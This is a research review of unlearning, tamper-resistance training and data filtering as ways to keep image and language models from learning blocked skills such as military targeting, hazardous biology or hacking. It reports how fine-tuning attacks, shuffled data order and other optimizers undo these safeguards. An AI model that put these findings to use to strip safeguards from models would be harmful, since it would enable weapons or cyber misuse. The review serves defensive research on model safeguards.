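Experiments on image classifiers can be cleaner than those on language models, because it is practical to retrain a classifier without the forgotten data. In *From Dormant to Deleted*, Siddiqui, Weller and colleagues (2025) used unlearning methods to remove the influence of some unusual airplane pictures from a small network trained on CIFAR-10, a dataset with ten classes. These pictures made up a tenth of the airplane class. Accuracy on them fell to about 50%, then rose to nearly 100% under many of the methods after fine-tuning on only the retained images. A network trained from scratch without the forgotten pictures stayed at 50%, so the retained images alone can't explain the recovery. This is strong evidence that the unlearned network still held hidden information, but that information was about particular pictures, and the network never lost the ability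 to recognize airplanes in general.

When researchers remove a whole class, the evidence is easier to misread. *An Illusion of Unlearning?* (2026) shows that classifiers with zero accuracy on a removed class can recognize it again once someone trains a new linear layer on their features. This doesn't by itself establish that they kept a hidden skill, because the test lacks a control that *Forgetting by Rewriting* (2026) includes. That paper compares classifiers of handwritten digits in two ways. The first refits the last layer on all the digits. The second fits a single linear map from a network's features to those of the original network, then tests how well the removed digit can be recognized.

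| Network | Accuracy on the removed digit after refitting the last layer | After mapping to the original features |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 97.5% | 97.1% |
| Retrained without the digit | 95.3% | 58.6% |
| Unlearned, four methods that had reached 0% | 94.9–98.5% | 84.1–96.5% |

The first test barely distinguishes a network that unlearned the digit from one that never trained on it, because features learned from the other nine digits are enough to recognize the tenth. The second test does distinguish them, and its results suggest that the unlearned networks kept information specific to the removed digit. Results on pictures of clothing showed the same pattern.

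If medical image encoders behave similarly, an attacker could easily teach one to find soldiers even if it had no hidden targeting skill. But digits are far simpler than forests, so the effect could be much larger or smaller.

Diffusion models, which generate pictures by gradually removing noise, can also regain erased concepts. *Unstable Unlearning* (2024) found that some fine-tuned models drew an erased object, such as an automobile, when the user had asked for something else, such as an airplane. Four of the seven erasure methods had this fault in at least one test, and the other three seemed robust.

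Li, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *Erased but Recoverable*, erased guns from Stable Diffusion and then fine-tuned it on four photographs of a dog. With an erasure method called ESD, the success rate of prompts for guns rose from 0.02 to 0.24 after the fine-tuning. With the team's own method, SHACE, which leaves the most stable parts of the network unchanged, it rose from 0 to 0.06. But for one set of prompts designed to get around the erasure, the success rate against ESD fell from 0.47 to 0.24. The team says that no existing method of this type guarantees protection against someone who trains directly on the erased concept.

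Some erased concepts return sooner than others. In *Projected Gradient Unlearning for Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2026), the concept of a golf ball returned after fine-tuning on 50 images, while Van Gogh's style took longer. The style did not return when it was erased with a version of ESD that edits only the layers linking text to image. The paper suggests that networks store objects in fewer places than styles, which is plausible but hard to establish from two concepts.

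### Why recovery is fast

One common explanation for why fine-tuning restores unlearned skills is that unlearning makes a shallow change and leaves the underlying features in place. *Unlearning Isn't Deletion* (2025) shows that small changes near a model's output can ruin its scores while its features remain intact. Fine-tuning then only has to repair the part near the output.

Xiao and colleagues offer a more precise version. They measured the directions along which a language model's representations of the forget set vary most. Unlearning mostly changed these dominant directions, and fine-tuning often reversed more than 90% of the change along them. Their simplified mathematical model predicts that after *n* steps of fine-tuning,

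share of the change reversed ≈ 1 − exp(−*c* *σ*² *n*),

where *σ*² is the variance along a direction and *c* is a constant. Suppose one direction has 100 times the variance of another. By the time fine-tuning has reversed 90% of the change along the first, it has reversed only about 2% along the second.

An experiment supports this only modestly. The cybersecurity score after fine-tuning was 31.6% when the unlearning ignored the 32 most dominant directions, 36.9% when it ignored 32 middling ones, and 37.6% when it ignored 32 random ones. Adding MCU to plain RMU lowered the final score on dates of historical events by about nine points, but lowered the scores on hazardous biology and cybersecurity by only about one. Most of the improvement in the full combination came from CIR, which also avoids common directions, but in a different way.

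Moving a model's weights further from the original ones may also make unlearning more durable, but the evidence is less settled. Siddiqui and colleagues found that unlearned classifiers resisted recovery better when their weights had moved further, and built more durable methods by increasing that distance. *Distance Is Not Enough* disputes that distance alone predicts durability in language models. Its model recovered less than the RMU and NPO models after ten passes through data that included the forgotten examples, with a score of 0.752 compared with 0.999 and 0.820. That is still substantial recovery, and its model was less useful than NPO's to begin with (0.405 against 0.568). Scrambling the weights would also move them a long way, so distance means little unless the model keeps its other skills.

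*Collapse of Irrelevant Representations (CIR) Ensures Robust and Non-Disruptive LLM Unlearning* (2025) gives the explanation that matters most for dual-use skills. It argues that most methods fail because they disrupt general representations that harmful and harmless skills share, which fine-tuning easily repairs. CIR, the method it introduces, concentrates on what is specific to the unwanted facts. The paper warns that this works for knowledge because the relevant representations are fairly rare, and that removing general tendencies will require a more elaborate way of choosing what to change.

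Detecting concealed objects probably relies on common features, so an unlearning method that avoids changing them might remove a model's knowledge of a particular tank but not its ability to find hidden tanks.

### What a hospital's own training might do

A hospital usually has to fine-tune a medical model for its own equipment and patients. Nobody seems to have tested whether training on medical images alone can restore a removed targeting skill. Research on medical unlearning has had other aims, such as removing data from particular patients, studies or institutions (*Hierarchy-Aware Multimodal Unlearning for Medical AI*, 2025). In *AMNESIA*, Davoudi, Iranmanesh and colleagues (2026) found that removing individual patients from medical language models also eroded knowledge of other patients with the same condition.

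Whether fine-tuning on medical images brings back the targeting skill probably depends on how the unlearning worked. If it trained the encoder to recognize outdoor scenes and scramble its output for them, colonoscopy frames would rarely trigger the scrambling, so training on those frames might leave it intact. An attacker could probably still undo it by training on a few forest pictures. If the unlearning instead weakened the shared features, polyp detection would suffer, and the hospital's training would push the model to rebuild them. That could accidentally bring back the targeting skill.

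Spider, the model that segments both polyps and camouflaged objects, became better at finding skin lesions when it was fine-tuned on transparent objects. This is a reason to take the second possibility seriously, but it is only a rough guide because nobody had tried to remove that skill first.

A direct test would compare the original model, the unlearned one and a third trained on the same medical data but never on concealed people or vehicles. Researchers would fine-tune all three on the same colonoscopy images, then measure how well each finds polyps and concealed people. If the unlearned model gained much more targeting skill than the third, the fine-tuning would have brought back skill that unlearning had hidden but not removed. If both gained equally, the skill would have come from features that medical work requires, and better unlearning wouldn't prevent it.

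Unlearning can be made more durable without making a model harder to adapt. *Not All Change Is Damage* (2026) reports that its method reduced the recovery of unlearned skills under both harmful and harmless fine-tuning, and also helped language models learn a new task, sorting news articles.

A developer that keeps the weights can also reapply the same unlearning update after each round of fine-tuning. *Gauss-Newton Unlearning for the LLM Era* shows that a provider can do this with little compute. A hospital that downloads the weights would have to do it itself, and it would need pictures of concealed people, which it has no medical reason to keep, to check the result.

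## Training a model to resist being adapted to a blocked task

A developer who expects attackers to fine-tune a model can simulate the attack during training and adjust the weights until the attack fails. In principle, this could protect even a model that never had the unwanted skill but has features that would make the skill easier to teach. A polyp model probably has such features.

### Rehearsing the attack

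Henderson and colleagues give an example close to the polyp case, in which someone adapts an object-recognition model so that a commercially available drone works as a loitering munition, a weapon that circles until it finds a target. The attacker's advantage is the gain from starting with the released model rather than with random weights. Task blocking aims to reduce this to zero or less. Henderson and colleagues average the advantage over several amounts of labeled data.

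Their training method, meta-learned adversarial censoring (MLAC), puts one training loop inside another:

1. In the inner loop, a simulated attacker takes a copy of the encoder, adds a head for the blocked task and trains both for *K* steps.
2. After each step, the program measures the copy's loss on other examples of the blocked task. This gives the losses ℓ₁ to ℓ_K.
3. In the outer loop, the program changes the real encoder to minimize ℓ(permitted task) − (ℓ₁ + … + ℓ_K)/*K*. The encoder therefore becomes a worse starting point for the attacker but stays good at the permitted task.
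4. The program also improves the attacker's initial head and learning rate (the size of its training steps), so that the encoder has to withstand a stronger attack in the next round.

With *K* = 0 and no correction for swapped labels, this reduces to the adversarial training that researchers used to remove information about race and age from chest X-ray networks.

Henderson and colleagues tested both methods on BERT-tiny, a very small language model, using short professional biographies. The permitted task was to predict each person's profession, and the blocked task was to predict their gender. After 50,000 rounds of MLAC, an attacker who fine-tuned the model on gender did about as well as one who started from random weights, regardless of the number of examples. MLAC simulated 16 steps of fine-tuning, which was enough to resist real attacks of up to 1,000 steps. Adversarial training did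 not appear to affect the attacker's results. The MLAC model could still predict professions and learned to do so from fewer examples than the ordinary BERT-tiny, although MLAC had already trained it on that task.

The failure of adversarial training is a reason for caution about the chest X-ray results. Even when one classifier can't predict race from a network's representations, the network can still be an excellent starting point for learning to predict it.

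After ten examples, a model with random weights could predict gender from the original biographies with over 90% accuracy, so pretraining could hardly help an attacker and there was little to block. The team therefore made the blocked task harder by replacing every pronoun with "they" or "their". Finding camouflaged people is much harder to learn from scratch, so an attacker gains more from a pretrained model and a developer gains more from blocking.

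### Blocking a task in an image model

Deng, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *SOPHON*, brought the idea to image models. They minimize

−(average loss on the blocked task after fine-tuning) + *μ* × (average loss on the original task),

where *μ* sets how much the original task counts. Training alternates between the two terms. For the first, the program simulates 50 steps of fine-tuning with randomly chosen learning rates and batch sizes, and sometimes replaces the model's last layer first, as a real attacker might.

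The usual classification loss is a poor choice for the first term, because its gradient grows as the model becomes more wrong, and training can spiral out of control. Deng and colleagues propose two replacements whose gradients shrink as the blocking succeeds:

- **Inverse cross-entropy** is −log(1 − *p*), where *p* is the probability the model gives to the correct class. Minimizing it pushes *p* toward zero. It requires labels and suppresses one task on a kind of image. A developer could use it to block guessing race from faces while leaving other uses of faces alone.
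- **Divergence from uniform** is −(1/*C*) Σ log(*C* *p*ⱼ), where *C* is the number of classes and *p*ⱼ is the probability of class *j*. It is lowest when the model considers every class equally likely. It needs no labels and suppresses every classification task on those images.

A polyp model has no legitimate use on forest pictures, so its developer could use the second loss. This would save some labeling, though the simulated attacker would still need labeled pictures to train on. The choice is harder for a general-purpose encoder, because suppressing everything in forest scenes would also stop ecologists and rescue teams from using it. The first loss might preserve those uses if the encoder can separate the tasks.

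In the main experiment, the original task was ImageNette, ten easily distinguished classes from ImageNet, and the blocked task was CIFAR-10, small pictures of animals and vehicles. The attacker fine-tuned the whole network. The results, as percentages of pictures classified correctly, were:

| Starting model | Original task | Blocked task before fine-tuning | After 5 epochs | After 20 epochs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
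| Random weights | – | – | 59.5 | 62.7 |
| Unprotected | 99.6 | 9.3 | 78.5 | 84.8 |
| Non-transferable learning | 90.2 | 10.3 | 72.5 | 84.4 |
| SOPHON | 96.2 | 10.0 | 10.5 | 15.2 |

After 20 epochs (passes through the training pictures, each 250 steps here), the attacker who started from the SOPHON model scored far lower than one who started from scratch. Guessing would score 10%. The protection lowered the score on the original task by only 3.4 points.

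Non-transferable learning, the proposed substitute for a removable image filter, works partly by pushing apart a network's representations of permitted and forbidden images. In the table, it looks as effective as SOPHON before fine-tuning. But its objective doesn't include fine-tuning, and 20 epochs of ordinary training undid it almost completely. If a polyp model's weights were downloadable, this method would prevent people from accidentally using the model on forest pictures, but not from deliberately adapting it.

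SOPHON also worked across five network designs and five blocked datasets, and final scores on the datasets ranged from 8.8% to 19.6%. It worked on an image generator too. After 20 epochs of training on faces, the protected generator still had an error of 0.705, compared with 0.479 for one trained from scratch.

These results depended on the attacker's optimizer, the rule that turns gradients into changes in the weights. The main tests used Momentum. Scores began to rise with Adagrad, Adadelta and Adam, which adjust the step size separately for each weight, so Deng and colleagues continued those runs for another 30 epochs. Scores reached 75.6% with Adam and 78.8% with Adadelta. With Adagrad they averaged 49.8%, but the standard deviation was 32 points, so the protection apparently held in some runs and failed in others. The attacks simulated in SOPHON's training also used Adam, but they lasted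 only 50 steps, while the real attack lasted 12,500.

Whether this counts as a failure depends on whether data or computing power matters more. Deng and colleagues calculate that the persistent attacker ended up 10 to 13 points ahead of one who trained from scratch, but needed about ten times as much training. The attacker gained from using the protected model by Henderson and colleagues' measure of data, but by their measure of computing power, the block still worked for any score that training from scratch could reach. For someone turning a polyp model into a soldier detector, labeled pictures are probably scarcer than computing time on a fairly small network, so the data measure is more relevant.

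### Making fine-tuning slow

Rehearsing attacks takes a lot of computing power and doesn't guarantee protection against an attack that wasn't rehearsed. In *Model Immunization from a Condition Number Perspective*, Zheng, Bai and colleagues (2025) looked instead for a property of the encoder that would slow the attacker down.

The loss curves more sharply in some directions than in others as the weights change. The matrix that describes this curvature is called the Hessian, and its condition number *κ* is the largest curvature divided by the smallest. When *κ* is large, the loss surface resembles a long, narrow valley. The steep sides force gradient descent to take small steps, and small steps make slow progress along the nearly flat floor. In the simplest case,

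(distance from the best weights after *t* steps)² ≤ (1 − 1/*κ*)ᵗ × (initial distance)².

Zheng and colleagues study an attacker who freezes the encoder and trains a new last layer. They call an encoder immunized if it meets three conditions:

1. For the blocked task, *κ* is much larger with the encoder's features than with the raw inputs.
2. For the permitted task, *κ* is no larger than with the raw inputs.
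3. The best achievable performance on the permitted task is about the same as before.

Two features are enough to see how an encoder can meet all three. Suppose that in colonoscopy frames the first feature has variance 1 and the second has variance 9, while in forest pictures it is the other way round, and that the features are uncorrelated. With a linear last layer and squared-error loss, the curvature along each feature is proportional to its variance, so *κ* is 9 for both tasks. Now the developer multiplies the first feature by 3, which multiplies its variance by 9:

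| | Variances before | *κ* before | Variances after | *κ* after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colonoscopy (permitted) | 1 and 9 | 9 | 9 and 9 | 1 |
| Forest (blocked) | 9 and 1 | 9 | 81 and 1 | 81 |

By the formula above, the number of steps that guarantees reaching 1% of the initial squared distance rises from about 40 to about 370 for the attacker and falls to one for the hospital. The change loses no information, because anyone can reverse it by dividing the feature by 3.

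The method works only because the two kinds of picture vary in different directions. If the forest pictures also had variances of 1 and 9, any change to the encoder would affect *κ* in the same way for both tasks. Zheng and colleagues show that when the main directions of variation match completely, no linear encoder can make one task slow and the other fast. This is the fine-tuning version of the shared-signal problem, except that the tasks must differ in the spread of their features rather than in how the answers depend on those features.

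In experiments with handwritten digits, the team treated recognizing one digit as the blocked task and recognizing another as the permitted one. Immunization worked for all 90 pairs. On average, *κ* rose to 6.3 times its original value for the blocked digit and fell to 0.15 times for the permitted one.

They also tried to slow ImageNet-trained networks' learning of a task that resembles vehicle identification, telling car models apart in the Stanford Cars dataset. In a vision transformer, *κ* for cars rose 7.9-fold and ImageNet accuracy rose from 81.8% to 82.8%. In a smaller convolutional network, *κ* rose only 2.4-fold and ImageNet accuracy fell from 68.2% to 62.4%. In both networks, a new last layer learned to recognize cars more slowly than with any other method tested. But the team changed only the final block of the transformer and the last two blocks of the convolutional network. The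 definition doesn't cover an attacker who attaches a new last layer to an earlier, unchanged layer or fine-tunes the whole network.

Slow learning is also a weaker obstacle than missing information. In the two-feature example, an attacker can bring *κ* back down to 1 by rescaling each feature to have variance 1, a routine step in data preparation. *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety* shows that this weakness is more general. For a broad class of methods that slow training, including the paper's own, an attacker who knows enough about the defense can restore fast learning by making the model larger, and the extra size grows only linearly. The paper concludes that lasting protection will require something other than controlling the speed of training.

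A high condition number may not make fine-tuning slow. Nguyen, Le and colleagues (2026), in *Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers*, point out that the formula above gives only an upper limit on the remaining distance, so the attacker may do much better. If the loss is steep at the released weights, early progress can be fast even when the condition number is high. Their method, BECON, therefore also trains the model so that the harmful loss is nearly flat at the released weights, and a small step of harmful fine-tuning barely lowers it.

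They tested the condition number and the plateau, separately and together, on the language model Llama-2-7B. A simulated customer fine-tuned the model on 1,000 examples, 80% of them mathematics problems and 20% harmful answers. Without protection, the model then gave harmful answers to 23.9% of malicious prompts. Raising the condition number alone lowered this to 20.1%, the plateau alone to 10.4%, and both together to 3.7%. The condition number seems to matter less than the plateau, at least in language models.

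### Tamper-resistant language models

Researchers have tested resistance to fine-tuning most thoroughly in language models. In *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024) introduced TAR, which resembles MLAC but uses a different loss. TAR first scrambles the model's representations of hazardous text, then trains the model against simulated fine-tuning attacks of 64 steps. When Tamirisa and colleagues tried to make the model's predictions during an attack as wrong as possible, the model learned to disrupt only the first few steps, and the attacker soon recovered. Rewarding the model for keeping those predictions as uncertain as possible was more successful and eventually worked throughout the simulated attack.

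They then ran 26 fine-tuning attacks, most of them 500 steps long, on versions of Llama 3 8B without its hazardous biology. The general knowledge test leaves out subjects close to biology:

| Version | General knowledge | Hazardous biology before attacks | Average after attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unprotected | 67.3% | 70.5% | 70.5% |
| RMU | 65.8% | 31.2% | 64.9% |
| TAR without rehearsed attacks | 59.7% | 27.3% | 61.6% |
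| TAR | 54.7% | 28.1% | 35.2% |

Guessing scores 25%, so TAR kept most of the hazardous knowledge inaccessible. The third row shows that the resistance came from rehearsing the attacks rather than from the initial scrambling. But TAR lowered general knowledge scores by almost 13 points, and by an average of 10.6 points across biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. The TAR model that Che and colleagues tested could barely write.

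TAR's success depended heavily on which attacks the team rehearsed. An early version failed against attackers who trained the model first on harmless text and then on hazardous text, after which hazardous scores averaged 58.7%. When the team added this attack to the rehearsals, the average fell to 29.7%. This is encouraging only if the developer can anticipate the attacks.

Qi, Wei and colleagues (2024), in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, re-tested TAR and RepNoise, a defense that pushes a model's representations of harmful questions and answers toward random noise. They used the models that the two teams had released and only the kinds of attack that the teams claimed their defenses could resist. Shuffling the training examples into a different random order made each defense fail in some runs. RepNoise's original test code had switched shuffling off. Using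 different training software or slightly different fine-tuning settings could also defeat the defenses.

Tamirisa and colleagues confirmed part of this and traced it to a bug. A software library had overridden their random seeds, so their test attacks used example orders the model had already trained against. They had originally claimed that TAR resisted up to 5,000 steps. In the corrected tests, it consistently resisted 500, but at 1,000 the result varied with the order of the examples. Qi and colleagues recommend stating such limits as precisely as the makers of safes do. For example, one standard rating certifies only that a safe can withstand an expert with common burglary tools for 15 minutes.

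In *A Few Steps Further*, Zloczower, Lenga and colleagues (2026) tested the simplest way to exceed such a limit, which is to keep training. They applied six defenses to four language models and fine-tuned each defended model on 9,000 harmful examples for three epochs, at each of three learning rates. All 72 runs made the model more harmful, by an average of 0.372 on a scale from 0 to 1. On Llama 3.1 at the highest learning rate, all six defended models ended with harmfulness scores within 0.013 of the undefended model's.

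However, a defense called VAA kept one model's harmfulness low throughout, and in several runs the attack succeeded only by damaging the model's general ability. The six defenses didn't include TAR or MLAC, but Zloczower and colleagues argue that these two have the same underlying weakness. Each trains the model against simulated attacks of limited length, and once the weights are public, nothing maintains the protection against a longer attack.

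Nguyen and colleagues found much the same when they fine-tuned protected versions of Llama-2-7B on harmful examples alone. The table shows the percentage of harmful answers to malicious prompts:

| Defense | 5 epochs | 20 epochs | 50 epochs | 100 epochs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TAR | 42.6 | 54.5 | 55.1 | 54.9 |
| RepNoise | 13.0 | 15.7 | 43.4 | 55.8 |
| BECON | 1.0 | 27.5 | 50.2 | 52.5 |

The comparison puts TAR at some disadvantage, because TAR worked much better at blocking hazardous knowledge than at preserving refusals. But all three defenses ended with nearly the same results. BECON delayed adaptation the most at first, while RepNoise was better at 20 and 50 epochs.

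Slowing an attacker down helps more when the developer controls the training. A company that lets hospitals fine-tune a model on its own servers can limit the number of epochs and the learning rate, so an attacker couldn't simply keep training until the model learned the blocked task. Someone who has downloaded the weights can train without those limits.

Resistance training can also make unlearning harder to undo. Nguyen and colleagues added BECON to the unlearning method NPO, then retrained the model on hazardous biology texts. After three epochs, it scored 26% on hazardous biology questions, compared with 51% for NPO alone. In a separate test with 60 hazardous examples, the scores were 36% with BECON and 63% without it. Both attacks were short, and the other results give little reason to expect the gap to last under longer ones.

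### Whether a hospital could still fine-tune the model

Hospitals have to adapt a model to their own equipment and patients, so one that resisted all fine-tuning would pass every attack test above and be nearly useless to them. The studies seldom check whether users can still teach a protected model new harmless tasks:

| Method | Blocked task | What the researchers checked on the permitted side |
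|---|---|---|
| MLAC | Predicting gender | Fine-tuning on professions, the task used during blocking |
| SOPHON | Recognizing other sets of pictures | Performance on the original task |
| Condition-number immunization | Recognizing other digits, car models or countries | Performance and *κ* on the original task |
| TAR | Hazardous knowledge | Fine-tuning on economics |
| BECON | Answering harmful requests | Fine-tuning on movie-review sentiment, news topics and school mathematics |

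Henderson and colleagues leave new permitted tasks to future work. Zheng and colleagues' definition refers to "other tasks", but their setting contains only one, the model's original task. So for the two methods in the table that were tested on image networks, neither paper showed that a user could teach the protected network a new, harmless task.

The language results are mildly encouraging. Fine-tuning a TAR model on economics texts raised its economics score from 59.7% to 64.7%, while its hazardous biology score rose by only two points. Tamirisa and colleagues don't report how much an unprotected model would have gained from the same texts, so TAR may still have slowed the learning. Nguyen and colleagues compared the BECON model with an unprotected model after fine-tuning. BECON scored 93.5% on sentiment (versus 93.9% for the unprotected model), 88.5% on news topics (versus 84.1%) and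 16.0% on mathematics (versus 18.2%).

None of these subjects is close to the blocked one. Economics has little to do with pathogens, but polyp detection and the detection of concealed people probably use many of the same features. Tamirisa and colleagues warn that when TAR resists an attack, the attacked model also loses much of its general knowledge. Ordinary users therefore have to keep material on the blocked topic out of their own training data, or they may ruin their model. A hospital can easily exclude images of concealed people, but its colonoscopy images will still contain faint boundaries and breaks in texture. If the resistance responds to those features, fine-tuning on polyps could trigger it.

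The danger is greater with defenses that Zloczower and colleagues call self-destruction, which deliberately make harmful fine-tuning wreck the model's other abilities. One of them, SEAM, trains the model so that a training step toward harmful answers also moves it away from useful ones. This makes sense if harmful and useful training push the weights in clearly different directions. If polyp pictures and soldier pictures push them in nearly the same direction, the hospital's fine-tuning would wreck the model's other abilities just as an attacker's would.

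A developer can check for this before starting. Let *g*ₘ be the gradient of the loss on new medical pictures and *g*ₜ the gradient of the loss on the blocked task. A small medical training step of size *η* changes the blocked task's loss by about

−*η* (*g*ₘ · *g*ₜ).

If the product is large and positive, each step that teaches the model about polyps also teaches it about soldiers, so a defense that stops the second kind of learning is likely to interfere with the first. If the product is near zero, the developer has more room to block one without harming the other. But the product describes only the first step from one set of weights, and blocking changes the gradients, so a value near zero wouldn't guarantee success.

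The outcome could be measured in the same way as the attacker's advantage:

medical cost(*n*) = best score from fine-tuning the unprotected model − best score from fine-tuning the protected one,

with the same *n* medical pictures and the same budget for both. The pictures should come from tasks that the developer didn't use during blocking, such as polyps filmed with a different endoscope, flat polyps with faint edges, and early lung infections. Small values of *n* matter most, since a hospital with plenty of labeled scans depends less on the starting model. The attacker in the same study should get several optimizers, including Adam, and far more steps than the developer rehearsed.

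## Leaving a skill out during training

Unlearning and resistance training both start from a finished model, which may already have the unwanted skill or most of what the skill requires. A developer who controls the original training can instead try to keep the model from learning the skill. Data filtering leaves the relevant material out of the training data. Newer methods keep the material but confine what the model learns from it to weights that the developer can delete afterwards.

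### Filtering hazardous biology

The most thorough test of filtering comes from O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*. They trained language models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on 550 billion tokens, once with all the text and several times without hazardous biology. Experts can't read hundreds of millions of documents, so the team built a cheap filter:

1. A large language model read 15,231 papers on hazardous biology and listed their technical terms. After a second check, 6,178 terms remained.
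2. A simple program searched every training document for these terms. About 92% of the documents passed without further review.
3. A small classifier, trained on about 198,000 labeled documents, examined those that contained two or more terms and rejected the ones it rated as hazardous.

Filtering added less than 1% to the computation needed for training. In the "strong" version, the team skipped the classifier and dropped every document with two or more terms. In the "weak" version, they used the classifier only for the last 50 billion tokens, a stage with extra scientific and instructional text.

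| Version | Hazardous biology, multiple choice | Hazardous biology, answers scored separately | General knowledge (MMLU) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 43.0% | 36.3% | 44.9% |
| Strong filter | 35.4% | 24.4% | 43.2% |
| Weak filter | 34.0% | 26.8% | 44.8% |

Random guessing scores 25%. Always picking the longest answer scores 46% on the original WMDP biology questions, so for the first column the team dropped every question that other models could guess from the options alone. For the second column, they measured the probability the model gave each answer without showing it the alternatives. By that measure, filtering removed all the hazardous knowledge. On multiple choice, the filtered models kept half or slightly more of their lead over random guessing, though some of that lead may come from skill at taking multiple-choice tests.

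General ability hardly changed. The strong filter lowered the average score on four tests by half a point, and the weak filter raised it by almost two points.

The effect on medicine is less clear. The team's test of harmless biology covers high-school and college questions but leaves out virology and medical genetics, because they overlap with the hazardous questions. The unlearning method RMU did some of its worst damage in virology. The list of terms was also deliberately broad. On a test set that included ordinary web documents, it caught 98% of the hazardous documents, but only 44% of the documents it flagged were hazardous. Its terms include "coronaviruses", "interferon response" and "subclinical case", and a clinical paper on COVID-19 could easily contain two of them. The strong filter therefore probably removed a lot of ordinary medical text.

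In the Anthropic study *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025) used a classifier to score every pretraining document for harmfulness and filtered out information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. At the threshold they chose, accuracy on hazardous questions fell from 33.7% to 30.8%, a loss of a third of the model's lead over guessing. Scores on harmless chemistry and biology, general knowledge, code and prose did not drop significantly. Of these, chemistry and biology scores fell most at stricter thresholds.

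This is only modest evidence that the two kinds of knowledge separate cleanly, because the unfiltered model scored less than nine points above guessing and the filtered model kept most of that lead.

The Anthropic study also shows that a filter can do well in testing and still fail in use. Chen and colleagues compared six ways of detecting harmful text, using documents written by a language model. The best method was to give Claude 3.5 Sonnet a description of the forbidden content. But when the team added this method as a second check on real training data, the resulting model did slightly better on hazardous questions than one trained without any filter. They suspect that the artificial documents didn't resemble real ones. A developer who tested an image filter on clear, staged pictures of soldiers could make the same mistake.

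### How long the ignorance lasts

Fine-tuning can't restore knowledge a model never had, so it has to teach the subject from the beginning. O'Brien and colleagues attacked their models by training them twice on 24,453 papers about hazardous biology, totaling 10,000 steps and 305 million tokens. The models trained on filtered data resisted more than ten times as long as models protected after training.

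Fine-tuning on harmless Wikipedia text left the filtered models' scores on hazardous topics unchanged, but it quickly undid circuit breaking. Circuit breaking is applied after training and turns the representations of hazardous text at right angles to their original directions.

The attack took about 17 hours on two graphics processors, so a lack of computing power wouldn't stop many attackers. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that anyone who can run 100 steps can probably run thousands. They expect the main obstacle to be good training data, since the WMDP questions and papers cost more than $200,000 to produce and genuinely dangerous material would be harder to collect. This argument doesn't apply well to targeting, because labeled pictures of camouflaged people are already public.

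Filtering also can't stop a model from using information that a user supplies. The team wrote 1,000 questions that were hard for a non-expert but easy for anyone who had the abstract of the relevant paper. With the abstract in the prompt, the filtered models answered well. Adding circuit breaking prevented this, but no combination of defenses worked against an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and supplied the abstract. A company that hosts its model could take advantage of this weakness by giving only trusted users access to a database of hazardous papers.

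Teaching the model false information didn't help much either. The team had a language model rewrite the hazardous papers with errors and added them to the final stage of training. The models learned the real material slightly more slowly when attackers tried to teach it to them, but their scores on hazardous knowledge often rose.

How far these results apply depends on what the developer wants to leave out. Other researchers had filtered toxic text and found that the models were sometimes easier to manipulate into bad behavior. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that filtering works for precise knowledge that comes from a small share of the documents, but not for general tendencies that a model can pick up anywhere. How a Leopard 2 differs from an M1A2 is a good example of such precise knowledge. Separating a faint object from its background is a skill rather than a tendency, but a model could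 learn it from almost any collection of pictures, so filtering would probably do much less to prevent it.

### A filtered model in public use

Moonshot, a Chinese AI company, used filtering on Kimi K3.1 Pro, an open-weight model with about 3 trillion parameters that it announced in October 2026. According to *Moonshot Curbs Hacking Ability In New Kimi Model* (2026), the company removed cyber-related data from the training text and from the simulated tasks in which the model practiced, but kept general coding skills. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, gives the results of Moonshot's in-house test, in which models try to exploit real software flaws:

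| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3, the predecessor | 33.3% |
| K3.1 Pro with the hacking material left in | 90.5% |
| K3.1 Pro as released | 81% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, a rival open model | 85.7% |

Leaving the hacking material out of training doubled the share of tasks that the model failed, from 9.5% to 19%. But the released model still solved almost 48 percentage points more of the tasks than its predecessor, so the removal prevented only about a sixth of the improvement.

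General skill probably explains most of what remained. To exploit a flaw, a model has to understand unfamiliar code, run tools, notice when an attempt has failed and try something else. Ordinary programming requires the same skills, which Moonshot wanted to keep.

Another explanation is possible, though. Maier (2026) points out in *Kimi K3.1 Pro* that the model has the same base as K3 and differs mainly in its later training, which included far more practice on tasks. If K3's original training text contained hacking material, filtering the later stages couldn't have removed it, and the extra practice may have taught the model to use it better. The filter may also have missed some material. Moonshot could tell these explanations apart by training a model from scratch without hacking material and giving it the same later training. If that model also scored around 80%, general skill would be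 enough to reach that score.

Moonshot said it aimed only to avoid releasing open weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability". The uncut version would have beaten DeepSeek's open model on this test, but the released one doesn't. This makes little difference to a determined attacker, who can use DeepSeek's model instead.

### Confining biology to removable weights

Filtering depends on correct labels. A document about medicine may contain a good deal of biology, and a filter has to either drop all of it or keep all of it. Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, avoid this choice with a method called selective gradient masking, or SGTM. Before training, the developer reserves a small part of every layer for the unwanted subject. If the subject is biology, the rules are:

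| Training text | Weights that run | Weights that learn |
|---|---|---|
| Labeled as biology | All | Only the reserved ones |
| Labeled as something else | All except the reserved ones | All except the reserved ones |
| Unlabeled | All | All |

After training, the developer sets the reserved weights to zero. The second rule is meant to make the rest of the network work without them.

Shilov and colleagues trained a 254-million-parameter model on English Wikipedia, where biology makes up 3.7% of the text. They compared SGTM with a weak filter, which dropped the biology articles, and a strict filter, which also dropped medicine, chemistry, and earth and environmental science. SGTM removed more of the model's biology knowledge than either filter.

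Even the weak filter made the model worse than one trained on everything at predicting text about the neighboring fields of medicine, chemistry and the environment. SGTM's loss on these fields was between those of the two filters. The paper reports only an average for the three fields, so medicine may have been affected more or less than the others. In general subjects, such as history and culture, SGTM had the same effect as losing 5% to 6% of the training compute.

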